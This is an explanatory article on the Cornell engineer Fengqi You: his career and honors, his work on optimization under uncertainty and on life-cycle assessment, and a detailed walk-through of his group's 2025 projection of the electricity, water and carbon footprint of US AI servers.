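# Fengqi You: career, research and work on the resource footprint of AI

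## Training, academic posts and honors

Fengqi You is a process systems engineer at Cornell University in Ithaca, New York, where he is the Roxanne E. and Michael J. Zak Professor in Energy Systems Engineering and runs the Process-Energy-Environmental Systems Engineering (PEESE) lab. Outside engineering, he is known mostly through news coverage of his work on subjects including bitcoin mining, microplastics that people swallow and, since 2025, the energy, water and carbon footprint of AI servers in the United States.

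### The field and its tools

Process systems engineering is the branch of chemical engineering that uses mathematical models to design, plan and run whole systems, such as plants and supply chains. In a dairy, for example, milk arrives every day regardless of demand and spoils quickly, while hard cheese occupies a cold room for months. If the cold room is the bottleneck, an engineer could spend a year improving the pasteurizer and gain almost nothing. A process systems engineer models the farm collections, vats, cold rooms and trucks together to see how a change in one affects the others.

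The main tool is the optimization model, a set of equations that finds the best decision, by a stated measure, among those that meet given limits. For a courier with ten parcels, the decision is the order of the stops, the measure is the distance driven, and the limits are the expected delivery times. In symbols, the courier wants the x that minimizes f(x) while g(x) ≤ 0, where x is the decision, f is the measure and g represents the limits. Ten stops allow 3,628,800 orders, which a computer can check one by one. Twenty stops allow about 2.4 quintillion, too many to check in any reasonable time, so a good deal of research in the field goes into methods that rule out most of the possibilities without checking them. The answer is best only by the chosen measure, so the shortest route may not be the one that burns the least fuel.

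A life-cycle assessment is an account of the resources a product uses and the pollution it causes, from raw material to disposal. A ceramic mug takes more energy to make than a paper cup and has to be washed in hot water, so it is better for the environment only after a certain number of uses. That number depends on the dishwasher, how local power plants make electricity, and where the paper cups end up. Most disagreements about life-cycle assessments are about assumptions like these.

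Much of Fengqi You's work combines life-cycle assessment with optimization. A life-cycle assessment scores an existing or proposed design, and an optimization model can use that score to search for a better one. The lab describes its research, in Expertise Finder's *Fengqi You, Cornell University*, as lying between chemical engineering and operations research, the mathematics of decisions such as routes, schedules and stock levels.

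### From Tsinghua to Cornell

Most of the dates here come from his CV, PEESE's *Fengqi You*. He earned a B.Eng. at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2005 and won a prize there for the best undergraduate diploma thesis. He completed his Ph.D. at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in 2009 under Ignacio Grossmann, a leading figure in optimization for the process industries.

In December 2009, he joined Argonne National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory outside Chicago, as an Argonne Scholar on a Director's Postdoctoral Fellowship. He worked in its Mathematics and Computer Science Division, according to his member profile at the International Society for Industrial Ecology. He was then a chemical engineer in his mid-twenties working among applied mathematicians and computer scientists, and his research has stayed roughly at the intersection of these fields.

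He left Argonne in August 2011 and started the next month as an assistant professor at Northwestern University, also in the Chicago area. In 2012–2013 he was one of 18 Searle Fellows in a year-long Northwestern program on teaching for early-career faculty. In 2013 he received an early-career award for energy research named for both Northwestern and Argonne.

He worked at Northwestern until June 2016 and joined Cornell in July. He went directly from assistant professor to an endowed chair, a professorship funded by a donor's gift, which is unusual. His CV lists no associate professorship in between. His home department at Cornell is the Robert Frederick Smith School of Chemical and Biomolecular Engineering.

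Fengqi You wrote *From optimization to real-world impact*, an update for his chair's donors covering 2023 to 2026, in which he credits their gift with bridging fields, with "operations research meeting energy and chemical engineering". The update is a thank-you note, but his affiliations support the description. His CV lists chemical engineering, operations research and information engineering, computer science, systems engineering, applied mathematics, and electrical, civil and mechanical engineering. Several of these are what Cornell calls graduate fields, groups of faculty from different departments who supervise doctoral students in a subject. A student who wants to work on power grids with him can therefore enter through electrical engineering or operations research.

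### Other roles at Cornell

Fengqi You also helps to lead three university-wide programs. The oldest of his current directorships is at the Cornell University AI for Science Institute, where the CV has him as co-director since 2022. (The update to donors puts this under 2023. The earlier year fits better with PEESE's *Schmidt AI4Sci Program* (2022), an October 2022 notice that he was co-leading a large AI for Science program with the Cornell computer scientist Carla Gomes.)

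That program is the Eric and Wendy Schmidt AI in Science Postdoctoral Fellowship. The co-leads run the program, which teaches fellows to use AI tools in their own sciences. In *2024 Schmidt AI in Science Postdoc (Ithaca)*, a job notice for ten fellows, Cornell University sought scientists and engineers whose main discipline was not computer science, operations research or mathematics.

Since 2024 he has directed the Cornell AI for Sustainability Initiative. The name mostly refers to using AI in work on energy, materials, food and climate, though he also studies the resources that AI itself consumes. The initiative brings in outside academics as visiting professors, who are asked to contribute to Cornell's teaching as well as its research, according to a call for nominations passed on by the Sorbonne's AI center (SCAI, *Cornell University AI for Sustainability Visiting Professorship*, 2024).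 It was still making these appointments in August 2026, when Columbia University announced one for a member of its civil engineering faculty. Visiting professors typically serve for two years and give seminars and guest lectures (Benitez, *Professor Steve Waiching Sun Selected as Cornell AI4S Visiting Professor*, 2026). The initiative also has a public seminar series, for which You has invited speakers on topics from climate policy to life-cycle assessment (You, *Cornell AI for Sustainability (AI4S) Seminar Speakers*).

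Doctoral training is probably the larger commitment. In 2024 the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic research outside medicine, backed a five-year traineeship in AI for sustainability at Cornell. In an update to donors, Fengqi You gave its size as 105 doctoral trainees from 16 graduate fields.

His third program is the Cornell Institute for Digital Agriculture, which supports the use of data, sensors and software in farming. He joined its faculty leadership committee in 2017, became associate director in 2021 and has been co-director since 2023. Much of the institute's work is bringing researchers together. It gives small early grants to teams whose two lead investigators must come from different Cornell colleges and have different expertise. Its website listed 58 such projects when The Cornell Daily Sun's *Digital Agriculture at Cornell a Possible Component of $30 Million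 in Settlement* (2026) described the program that January. Julio Giordano, the institute's associate director, told the paper that these grants had attracted "hundreds of millions of dollars" in further funding. That is an insider's estimate, and it doesn't show how much of the money would have come without the grants. The institute also runs an annual workshop, an annual hackathon and a monthly seminar series. The settlement in the headline, between Cornell and the Trump administration, commits the university to spend $30 million on agricultural research over three years and mentions digital agriculture by name, but in January it was not yet known how much would reach the institute.

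Fengqi You chaired Ph.D. studies in systems engineering at Cornell from 2018 to 2024, according to his CV, but *Professor Fengqi You*, a biography on the website of Sunway University in Malaysia, still lists him as chair. The ISIE profile, which otherwise has almost the same wording, omits the post, as does FOPAM's conference biography, *AI for Science and Sustainability*. The Sunway text is most likely an old one that nobody updated. Some biographies also still list him as associate director of the Cornell Energy Systems Institute, a post that ended in 2023.

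### Honors

He has won more than 25 major awards, according to ISIE. Twelve of his honors, counting those on his CV and the 2026 announcements, come from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE). These twelve are good evidence of how other chemical engineers regard him, but weaker evidence about any particular result, since most of them reward work over many years.

His first major award was the Ken Meyer Award, which Carnegie Mellon gave him in 2010 for the best doctoral thesis. In 2016 he received the NSF's CAREER award, which is more a research grant than a prize and is reserved for early-career faculty who combine research with teaching. PEESE's *Honor*, the lab's list of awards, gives the project's title as "A Computational Framework for Multiscale Optimization of Sustainability for Process Supply Chains". The grant ran until 2021, so most of the work took place at Cornell.

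He shared the 2020 O. Hugo Schuck Award with Chao Ning, then his doctoral student. The American Automatic Control Council gives the award for the best papers at its annual conference. Control engineers design systems that correct themselves as conditions change, as a thermostat does, so the award shows that his methods had found readers outside chemical engineering.

Britain's Royal Society of Chemistry made Fengqi You a Fellow in 2021, a senior grade of membership for people who have contributed substantially to the chemical sciences. AIChE's board elected him a Fellow, its highest grade of membership, in 2022. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) made him a fellow in 2023. This is the broadest recognition of the three, because AAAS draws its fellows from every branch of science.

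In 2024 he won an Amazon Research Award and AIChE's Lawrence K. Cecil Award, which recognizes chemical engineering that protects or improves the environment. His lab, PEESE, announced two more AIChE awards on June 10, 2026, in *Two 2026 AIChE Awards* (2026). The Professional Achievement Award for Innovations in Green Process Engineering recognizes his work on life-cycle methods, which the lab also credits to generations of students and collaborators. This is separate from the Innovations in Green Process Engineering Award, which he won in 2020. AIChE also invited him to give a plenary talk on AI for sustainability at its annual meeting in Minneapolis on November 10, 2026.

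The other 2026 award, the David Himmelblau Award, goes to people who have made new computer aids for chemical engineering education, with a significant contribution in the past decade. His main contribution is a pair of free online textbooks, one on computational optimization and one on chemical process design, which he developed with hundreds of students. *Fengqi You is the 2026 Recipient of the David Himmelblau Award*, a notice from CACHE, the nonprofit that helps fund the prize, also mentions the courses he created at Cornell, including deep learning, industrial data analytics, and AI for energy systems.

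### Editing and citations

Fengqi You has been an editor of *Computers & Chemical Engineering*, the main journal of process systems engineering, since 2016, and field chief editor of *Frontiers in Chemical Engineering* since 2019. He has also been an associate editor of *Science Advances* and *IEEE Transactions on Control Systems Technology* since 2020, and of *Applied Energy* since 2024.

His citation counts have risen quickly, so an undated figure means little. *Fengqi You*, a biography from about 2020 on the site of the American Automatic Control Council (A2C2), lists more than 150 journal articles and an h-index of 57, meaning that 57 of his papers had each been cited at least 57 times. The ISIE profile, from about 2025, lists more than 300 articles and an h-index of 90. An h-index can only rise, and each paper counts in full for every co-author, so for the head of a large lab it measures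 the group's output as much as his own.

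## Research on optimization and environmental footprints

As a doctoral student, Fengqi You worked on how a company should lay out its warehouses when it can't know what its customers will order. He still works on decisions under uncertainty, and his group now also measures the energy and materials that products and habits use and the pollution they cause.

### Warehouses and uncertain demand

A company that supplies customers from warehouses keeps safety stock, extra goods for weeks when orders run above average. Suppose it has three customers, and each one's weekly orders have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around an average) of 10 units. If orders follow a bell curve, 19.6 units of safety stock (1.96 standard deviations) will cover one customer's orders in about 97.5% of weeks. If each customer has its own warehouse, the three warehouses need 3 × 19.6 = 58.8 units in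 total.

One warehouse serving all three customers needs less safety stock because they rarely all have a heavy week at once, an effect engineers call risk pooling. When demands are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up. The combined variance is 100 + 100 + 100 = 300, so the warehouse needs 1.96 × √300 = 33.9 units, 42% less than three separate warehouses would need. If a cold spell makes all three customers order more in the same week, the combined standard deviation can rise to 30, which removes the saving.

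Pooling also means longer drives, so the company has to weigh stock against transport. The model in *Optimal Supply Chain Design with Multi-Echelon Stochastic Inventory and Risk-Pooling*, by Fengqi You and Grossmann, does this for a whole network at once. It picks the warehouse sites, assigns customers to warehouses and warehouses to plants, and sets the shipments and the stock at every point. They assumed that each site orders back up to a fixed level and that demand follows a bell curve with a cap on it. These assumptions let them replace the random demand with ordinary equations, though the equations contain square roots.

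The square roots make the problem hard to solve. In the example, the first customer at a warehouse adds 19.6 units of safety stock, the second adds 8.1 and the third 6.2. The cost of serving a customer from a given warehouse therefore depends on who else it serves, so customers can't be assigned one by one. For example, warehouse A might hold 39.2 units for four such customers, while warehouse B is slightly closer to all of them. Moving one customer to B raises the total stock to 53.5 units, so a program that tries one change at a time may never find that moving all four brings the stock back to 39.2 and shortens every trip.

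Each possible site is also a yes-or-no choice, so 200 sites give about 1.6 × 10^60 combinations. When costs rise linearly, standard software can often rule out most of them with quick calculations, but square roots make those calculations much less reliable.

Fengqi You and Grossmann first rewrote the problem so that each awkward term depended on a single variable. They then used Lagrangean relaxation, which removes the limits that tie parts of the problem together and adds a penalty for breaking them, so that each part is small enough to solve separately. Removing limits can't raise the minimum cost, so the true minimum is at least the answer to this relaxed problem and at most the cost of any design that obeys all the limits. If the relaxed answer is $9.8 million and the company has a design that costs $10 million, that design costs at most about 2% more than the cheapest possible one,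 and the company can decide whether to keep looking.

They added three rules of thumb to speed this up and tested the method on supply chains for chemicals and industrial gases, with up to 20 plants, 200 possible distribution centers and 250 customers. The method found solutions close to the best possible in reasonable computing time. These results are good evidence that it can handle networks of a realistic size, but they don't show how much a real company would save. The pair's article on the problem, *Integrated multi‐echelon supply chain design with inventories under uncertainty*, appeared in the *AIChE Journal* in 2010.

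### Planning for the worst case

The warehouse model needs a bell curve for each customer, but a real company usually has only some past orders. Fengqi You worked on this problem with Chao Ning at Cornell, and they reviewed the options in *Optimization under Uncertainty in the Era of Big Data and Deep Learning* (Ning and You, 2019). In stochastic programming, a planner minimizes the average cost over all outcomes, weighted by probability. A planner can also accept a small chance, say 5%, that the plan breaks one of its limits. Both approaches assume that the planner knows the probabilities, and a plan built on the wrong ones can do badly once new data arrive.

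Robust optimization does not require exact probabilities. The planner specifies a set of possible outcomes, called the uncertainty set, and looks for the plan that performs best in the worst case within that set. The resulting plan depends largely on which outcomes the set includes.

Suppose the three customers each order 100 units a week on average and never stray from that by more than 20. The simplest set, a box, allows every customer any value from 80 to 120. Its worst case is 360 units, with all three at their highest in the same week, which is unlikely. A budgeted set writes customer i's demand as

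uᵢ = ūᵢ + Δuᵢzᵢ, with −1 ≤ zᵢ ≤ 1 and Σ|zᵢ| ≤ Γ,

where ūᵢ is the average (100), Δuᵢ is the largest deviation (20), and zᵢ is the share of that deviation that occurs. Γ limits the total. At Γ = 3 the worst case is the box's 360 units, and at Γ = 1 it is 320, so the planner can use Γ to choose how cautious to be. At Γ = √3 it is about 335, almost the same as the 333.9 (300 plus the pooled safety stock) that the bell curves gave.

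The budgeted set still does not reflect patterns in past orders. Suppose two of the customers compete for the same buyers, so that when one orders 120, the other orders about 80. A budgeted set with Γ = 2 includes a week in which both order 120, so the company pays to prepare for it. A set fitted to past orders would leave that week out.

Others had worked on data-driven robust optimization before Ning and Fengqi You. *Data-Driven Robust Optimization* (2014) gave a general method for building uncertainty sets from data with statistical tests, in which the shape of each set depends on the tests and assumptions used. Fengqi You's group used more machine learning. In 2017 he and Ning published a general framework for the approach, and in 2018 they published a second that combined it with stochastic programming. Another 2017 paper, with Shang and Huang, used kernel learning, which can fit a curved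 boundary around a set of data points.

The 2017 framework with Ning is also adaptive, meaning that some decisions can wait. A company has to build a warehouse before it knows the demand, but it can reroute its trucks afterwards. A traditional robust plan fixes the routes in advance as well, and tends to overspend. Ning and You give the general adaptive problem as

min over x of [ cᵀx + max over u in U of ( min over y of bᵀy ) ].

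Here x is what the company builds now, u is the demand that occurs, U is the uncertainty set, y is the response (such as the new routes), and c and b are costs. The company chooses x knowing that it can choose the best y once it knows u. The nested structure makes the problem hard to solve, so much of the research in this area is about algorithms.

Chemical engineers have used adaptive robust optimization in plant design, scheduling and supply chains. In 2023 Hu and Fengqi You applied a data-driven form of it to buildings with several heating and cooling zones, where the controller has to keep people comfortable even though future conditions are uncertain.

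A robust plan's guarantee covers only the outcomes in its set. If the records come from ten mild winters, the set may well leave out a severe one, and the plan offers no protection against it. A program also usually learns the set before it optimizes, so the learning doesn't account for which errors would most harm the plan. Ning and You proposed feeding the optimization results back into the learning as a direction for future research. Excess caution also remains a problem, and is the main concern of *On Data-Driven Robust Optimization With Multiple Uncertainty Subsets* (2025), which cites both of their frameworks.

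### Solar panels

Jiyao Gao and Fengqi You worked on including environmental damage in this kind of planning. Their paper *Design a Sustainable Supply Chain under Uncertainty using Life Cycle Optimisation* combines life-cycle assessment and stochastic programming in one supply chain model, with both raw material supply and product demand uncertain. They scored each design per unit of product. This matters because a model that only minimized total pollution could do so by producing nothing.

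Many of the group's footprint studies compare a few scenarios rather than search for a best design. In *Reshoring silicon photovoltaics manufacturing contributes to decarbonization and climate change mitigation*, Liang and You (2023) examined how emissions would change if the US made all its own silicon solar panels. They followed one square meter of panel from the quartz mine to delivery in the US, both for the imports of 2010, 2015 and 2020 and for full US production every five years from 2020 to 2050.

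If the panels imported in 2020 had been made in the US, their production would have emitted 23% less greenhouse gas and used 4% less energy. The main reason was electricity, which silicon purification uses in large amounts. Shipping mattered little, since it took only about 1% of the energy. Malaysia, which supplied 38% of the imports, got 46% of its power from coal, compared with about 20% in the US, and making panels there caused 42% more emissions. Panels from Vietnam, however, took 5% less energy than American ones, partly because Vietnam has a lot of hydropower, which wastes little energy.

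The abstract gives larger figures, with emissions 30% lower and energy use 13% lower if the US completes the move by 2035, and 33% and 17% lower by 2050. These figures compare future American factories with the imports of 2020, so they include the effect of a cleaner American grid. On a related measure that also accounts for sunlight and panel efficiency, Liang and You attribute 23 points of the 31% fall by 2035 to moving the factories and 8 to the grid. But exporting countries may also clean up their grids by 2035, so the 23% figure for 2020 is the better guide to the effect of relocation itself. That saving still depends on whose panels the US stops buying, and was 30% relative to China but only 3% relative to Singapore.

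The scenarios also assume that the US brings all of this manufacturing home. Liang and Fengqi You say it is uncertain when that might happen because of trade barriers, financing and a shortage of workers. When they tested several other assumptions, counting nine supplier countries in 2015 instead of six changed emissions by less than 2.5%, while using thinner silicon wafers and wasting less silicon in sawing cut emissions from one type of Chinese panel by 29%. They left the wafer result out of their main results because wafer thickness had changed by no more than 5% between 2015 and 2020. Still, how factories cut silicon could affect emissions about as much as which country they are in.

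The most prominent of the solar studies is about perovskites, a family of crystals that make cheap and efficient solar cells but usually contain lead. *Aqueous-based recycling of perovskite photovoltaics* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes a way to take the cells apart with water and other relatively harmless solvents, where earlier methods mostly relied on hazardous ones. The paper combines laboratory chemistry with the kind of life-cycle assessment that Fengqi You's group does. Feng Gao of Linköping University in Sweden was a senior collaborator.

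The process begins with heating the cell at 150 °C for three minutes, which softens the plastic seal so that the cover glass comes off. After removing the upper layers, the researchers soak the cell in water at 80 °C with three additives. Sodium acetate binds to the lead, making it dissolve. Sodium iodide makes the material come back out as perovskite rather than plain lead iodide, and hypophosphorous acid keeps the iodide from spoiling so the solution can be reused. Perovskite crystals form as the water cools by about 10 °C an hour. The team recovered 99% of the perovskite by weight. Cells made with it converted 21.9% of the light into electricity on average, compared with 22.1% for cells made with fresh material, and cells on their fifth round of recycling reached 21.8%.

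Recycling the cells instead of sending them to landfill cut the depletion of metals and minerals by 96.6% and the toxicity linked to cancer by 68.8%. At a large solar farm whose panels last 15 years, three rounds of recycling also lowered the cost of electricity from 4.99 to 4.05 cents per kilowatt-hour. The saving was larger (31.3%) for panels that last five years, because without recycling their owners have to buy new material more often.

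*Remanufacturing Perovskite Solar Cells and Modules* (2024) cites studies in which bulk recycling of solar panels did no better than landfill, because grinding the panels and remelting the glass take so much energy. Washing the layers off intact avoids most of that energy use.

The bigger doubt is about scale. The test cells had a working area of 0.06 square centimeters, while the assessment is for a square meter, more than 160,000 times as large. Xiao and colleagues took their estimates for industrial equipment from earlier literature. They also assumed copper electrodes instead of the gold ones in the laboratory cells, because industry was unlikely to use gold. The environmental savings are projected from measured recovery rates, so they could change a good deal once someone builds a recycling plant. A year later, *Sustainable and Circular Materials for Photovoltaic Power Plants* (2026)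 called for better data on industrial-scale perovskite panels and for tests with less favorable recovery rates.

### Remote work and bitcoin

In 2023 his group applied the same kind of accounting to two uses of computers. One study, published in *PNAS* with researchers from Microsoft, was about remote work. Someone who works from home saves a commute, but also heats a home that would otherwise be empty and may drive more for errands. The office saves little energy if it stays open for the half of the staff who still come in. The footprint of remote work therefore depends on habits and buildings as well as on computers.

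This is probably why published estimates disagree so much. *Digital transformation in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (2025) cites a review by Hook and colleagues in which the net effect of remote work on energy use in transport and buildings ranged from a 15% cut to almost nothing (0.01%). Indirect effects like these are typically larger than the devices' own energy use, and harder to model. Any single percentage for remote work, whether from his group or another, depends on assumptions about how people live.

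The other study looked at bitcoin mining as a buyer of surplus renewable power. Bitcoin miners run computers that compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winner receives new coins. Miners can operate almost anywhere with electricity and an internet connection, and they can stop at short notice. They could therefore buy power from a wind farm that produces more than the grid can take, or that is still waiting for a grid connection. The income could help pay for more wind and solar power.

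A follow-up from his group, *Climate sustainability through a dynamic duo* (2024), added green hydrogen (hydrogen made with renewable electricity) and found that the benefits varied significantly across US states. It treated bitcoin as a "virtual energy carrier", meaning that mining converts power that nobody nearby could use into value that can be moved elsewhere.

The argument depends on miners cutting back when renewable power is scarce. If they run around the clock to pay off their machines, they will draw on fossil fuels whenever the wind drops. There is also little reliable information on miners' current energy sources. *Economic estimation of Bitcoin mining's climate damages* (2022) reports estimates of the renewable share ranging from 25% to 73%, with no primary data to settle the matter. Some of the spread comes from timing, since the industry lost a good deal of hydropower when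 China banned mining in 2021. His group's studies are best read as descriptions of what mining could do for renewable energy under the right conditions, not as a defense of the industry as it is.

### The turn to AI

Bitcoin mines and data centers are both buildings full of chips, and their emissions depend heavily on the local power supply. According to Inside Climate News' *‘It’s Not Too Late’*, Fengqi You started modeling the footprint of data centers three years before November 2025. That would be around the end of 2022, before either of the 2023 studies came out, so the projects must have overlapped, and the studies probably weren't what led him to AI.

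He explained to the reporter that AI was growing very fast, and it was clear to him that this growth would have to fit in with plans for the power grid, water and other resources, but "there were no discussions about these topics". His team wanted to supply "real numbers". He was recalling this three years later, while presenting the results, and "no discussions" is probably too strong.

The modeling that began around 2022 became a paper on AI servers in the United States, which *Nature Sustainability* published in November 2025. It is unclear whether Amazon, one of the largest operators of data centers, helped pay for the work, because PEESE lists Fengqi You's 2024 Amazon Research Award without the project's title.

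## How his group projected the footprint of US AI servers

In *Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers* (2025), Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues projected the electricity use, water use and carbon emissions of AI servers in the United States from 2024 to 2030. An AI server is a computer that uses several specialized chips to train or run AI models.

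Tianqi Xiao and Fengqi You, both at Cornell, designed and carried out the research for the paper. Xiao, who is not the Xiao of the perovskite study, wrote the first draft, and Fengqi You supervised the project and raised the money. Their co-authors, Francesco Fuso Nerini of KTH in Stockholm, Damon Matthews of Concordia University in Montreal and Massimo Tavoni of Politecnico di Milano, helped review and edit the text.

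The National Science Foundation and, in part, the Schmidt postdoctoral program that Fengqi You co-leads funded the study. Amazon isn't listed in the acknowledgements, so his Amazon award presumably paid for something else. The authors declare no competing interests.

Anyone can rerun the calculation using the public code and data in PEESEgroup's *US-AI-Server-Analysis*, which are licensed for reuse. The main scripts take a few seconds on an ordinary computer, but they read the power grid figures from ready-made files. Changing the assumptions about the grid requires installing and running a separate, much larger model.

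### From chip packaging to servers

Companies publish little about how many AI servers they buy, so Xiao and Fengqi You started from a manufacturing bottleneck, a packaging process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The process joins several small chips and stacks of fast memory on a single base, as the research group Epoch AI explains. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) does nearly all of this packaging, so its capacity limits how many top-end servers anyone can build. De Vries-Gao (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, also worked from CoWoS capacity because it is one of the few figures on AI hardware that analysts broadly agree on.

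The number of servers shipped in a year is

N = C × R × Σ(rᵢnᵢ) / 8,

where C is the number of wafers TSMC can package, R is the share of them that goes to top-end AI servers, rᵢ is the share of chip type i, nᵢ is how many chips of that type a wafer yields, and 8 is the number of chips in a server. R rises from 40% in 2022 to 54.3% in 2025. After that the team held it constant, because they had no later data.

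Suppose TSMC packages 100,000 wafers in a year and each yields 16 chips. If 54.3% of those chips go into AI servers, that is 868,800 chips, enough for 108,600 servers with eight chips each. The team assigned 53% of servers to the United States, or about 57,600 in this example, and assumed each runs for four years.

Most of the hardware figures come from Nvidia's DGX servers. The paper's formula labels R "Nvidia", but the text defines it as the share for all top-end AI servers, so it's hard to tell whether the count includes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Both companies are large users of CoWoS. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025. They also used over 90% of the high-bandwidth memory by value, so a memory shortage could become the bottleneck instead.

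The team ran five scenarios. In the mid-case, packaging capacity grows slightly after 2026 and servers need more power as their chips get bigger. The low-demand scenario assumes slower growth and less power per server. The low-power scenario keeps the mid-case capacity but makes the servers more efficient. The high-application scenario combines efficient servers with high packaging capacity to represent a rebound effect, in which efficiency makes each use cheaper and total use rises. The high-demand scenario assumes more capacity, more power per server and faster adoption of new models.

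These scenarios are largely about supply, despite names like "high demand". They assume that someone will buy and run whatever the factories can make.

### Following one server

A server draws power even when idle. The team assumed that its power rises in a straight line from there as its chips get busier:

P = P_idle + (P_max − P_idle) × u,

where u is utilization, the share of the chips' capacity in use. Idle power is 23% of the server's rating and maximum power is 88%. (The methods text gives these two values in reverse order, which would mean that a server uses less power the harder it works. The paper's sensitivity chart has them the right way round.)

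Utilization depends on whether chips are training models or running finished ones, which is called inference. In logs from computing clusters, about 50% of the chips appeared to be active in inference and 90% in training. In experiments, an active chip appeared to run at about 50% of its capacity in inference and 80% in training. Multiplying these figures gives a utilization of 25% for inference and 72% for training. With 70% of capacity assigned to inference and 30% to training, the average is 0.7 × 25% + 0.3 × 72% = 39.1%.

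A server rated at 10 kW therefore draws 2.3 + (8.8 − 2.3) × 0.391 = 4.8 kW on average, or about 42,400 kWh a year. The straight-line rule is well tested for ordinary processors, but Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that there is less evidence for the graphics chips in AI servers.

The building needs electricity too, mainly for cooling. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use, and 1.0 is the ideal. Servers use 89% of the electricity in the mid-case, which implies a PUE of about 1.12, much better than the industry average of 1.58. The example server's total is about 47,500 kWh.

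Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the liters of water used on site per kilowatt-hour of electricity used by the computers. Evaporating water removes heat efficiently, so a data center with a low PUE often has a high WUE. The team didn't know how each AI data center cools its servers, so they adapted a model by Lei and Masanet that estimates both measures from the local climate, and used optimization to find the best and worst possible values in each state. They used the midpoint as their base value, which is a sensible way to handle missing data but is an assumption rather than a measurement.

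Most of the water is used elsewhere, at power plants. The water footprint in the study is water used on site for cooling plus water used to generate the electricity supplied. Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, gives the usual formula:

water = E × WUE + E × PUE × w,

where E is the electricity the computers use and w is the water used per kilowatt-hour generated.

The team took the values of w and the matching carbon figures from ReEDS, a National Renewable Energy Laboratory model that projects how the US power system will develop. They fed the expected demand from data centers into the model, so its projected grid reflects AI's growth.

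To estimate where the servers would be, the team added up the floor area of large data centers in each state belonging to Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Tesla, including those under construction. Virginia has the largest share. The sites under construction barely changed the states' shares, so the team kept them fixed through 2030. Northern Virginia's continued lead, which Inside Climate News reported as one of the study's projections, is therefore closer to an assumption.

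The mid-case results imply that a data center uses an average of about 1.6 liters of water on site for each kilowatt-hour its servers consume. Each kilowatt-hour the data center buys would, on average, use about 3.5 liters of water and emit 0.154 kg of CO2-equivalent at the power plant. At these rates, the 10 kW server would cause about 7.3 metric tons of emissions a year. It would also use 68 cubic meters of water on site and 166 at power plants, which matches the paper's split of 29% direct and 71% indirect.

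The carbon figure is low compared with the recent US power plant average of around 0.35 kg per kilowatt-hour, so the projection assumes a much cleaner grid within a few years. The ReEDS runs include the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 law that subsidized clean power. Congress cut back its support for wind and solar in July 2025, while the paper was under review, so the mid-case now looks optimistic about carbon emissions.

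### Annual averages and 2030 levels

Across the five scenarios, US AI servers cause greenhouse gas emissions equivalent to 24 to 44 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year. Their water footprint is 731 to 1,125 million cubic meters a year. Inside Climate News compared the upper ends of these ranges with the emissions of 10 million cars and the water use of 10 million Americans.

These figures are annual averages over 2024 to 2030. Mid-case emissions total 187.5 Mt over the seven years, or 26.8 Mt a year, which matches the paper's annual figure for that scenario. The water total of 6,020 million cubic meters likewise averages out to the paper's 860 million a year.

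PEESE gives the ranges as amounts "per year by 2030", and Oxford's Environmental Change Institute, where Fuso Nerini is an honorary research associate, also dates them to 2030. KTH is more careful in *AI servers could use ten percent of U.S. electricity by 2030* (2025), dating only the electricity figure and giving carbon and water as amounts "each year".

Projected emissions in 2030 are well above the annual average because the number of servers keeps growing. With the best practices the team considered, mid-case emissions total 49.9 Mt, an average of 7.1 Mt a year, but Xiao and colleagues put them at about 11 Mt in 2030. If emissions without those practices grow in the same proportion, they reach roughly 41 Mt in 2030, about 50% above the 26.8 Mt average. Readers who take the headline ranges as 2030 levels are therefore probably underestimating the model's projection for that year.

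Oxford's electricity figures support the same conclusion. They range from 220 to 532 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) for 2030, while the paper's annual averages run from 147 to 245 TWh. Both sets probably come from the same model. Xiao and colleagues estimate that Texas might have to supply 74 to 178 TWh under their preferred siting plan, about 34% of Oxford's figure at each end of the range.

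Oxford thus pairs electricity use in 2030 with emissions averaged over seven years. Dividing its 44 million tonnes by its 532 TWh gives about 0.08 kg of emissions per kilowatt-hour. The paper's upper figures give 0.18 kg, more than twice as much.

Oxford also describes its range as up to 10% of current US electricity use. However, 532 TWh is closer to 13% of the official 2025 estimate of 4,195 TWh given in TrendForce's *AI Power Demand Intensifies Regional Electricity Price Pressure* (2026). It is also about four-fifths of the 649 TWh that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) projects for all US data centers in 2030 in its reference case.

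### Location, grid and efficiency

The team also calculated how much the mid-case would change with better or worse choices about where servers go, how fast the grid adds renewable power, and how efficiently operators run their data centers. The totals below cover all seven years, with carbon in Mt CO2-equivalent and water in millions of cubic meters.

| | Carbon, best | Carbon, worst | Water, best | Water, worst |
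|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-case total | 187.5 | 187.5 | 6,020 | 6,020 |
| Location | −91.7 | +169.4 | −3,102 | +21,302 |
| Grid | −24.8 | +42.4 | −134 | +136 |
| Efficiency | −21.2 | +23.7 | −1,935 | +2,179 |
| Result | 49.9 | 423.0 | 849 | 29,638 |

Location has the largest effect on the footprint. In the best case, all the servers are in the quarter of grid areas with the lowest footprint per kilowatt-hour, which cuts carbon by 49% and water by 52%. In the worst case, they are all in the highest quarter. One sentence in the paper gives 92 Mt for the grid and 25 Mt for location, but the chart and the percentages show the reverse.

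Choosing sites only for low carbon emissions raises water use, because the West Coast and New England get some of their clean power from hydroelectric dams, whose reservoirs lose a lot of water to evaporation. Choosing sites for low water use reduces both water use and carbon emissions.

The worst-case water figure deserves little weight, because most of it must be evaporation from hydropower reservoirs, and how much of that to attribute to electricity is a matter of convention. The figure works out at more than 20 liters per kilowatt-hour, while Masanet reports that other kinds of power plant consume less than 5. Masanet cites an estimate of 84 liters per kilowatt-hour for US hydropower if all the evaporation is attributed to electricity. The estimate drops to 4.32 liters after subtracting the water the land would have lost without the dam and dividing the rest between electricity and other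 uses, such as irrigation and flood control.

On its own, a grid with cheap renewables cuts carbon by 15%, and one with expensive renewables raises it by 20%. Either way, the water footprint changes by no more than 2.5%. (The grid's share in the table is slightly different, at 13% and 23%, presumably because the effects overlap once the team combines them.)

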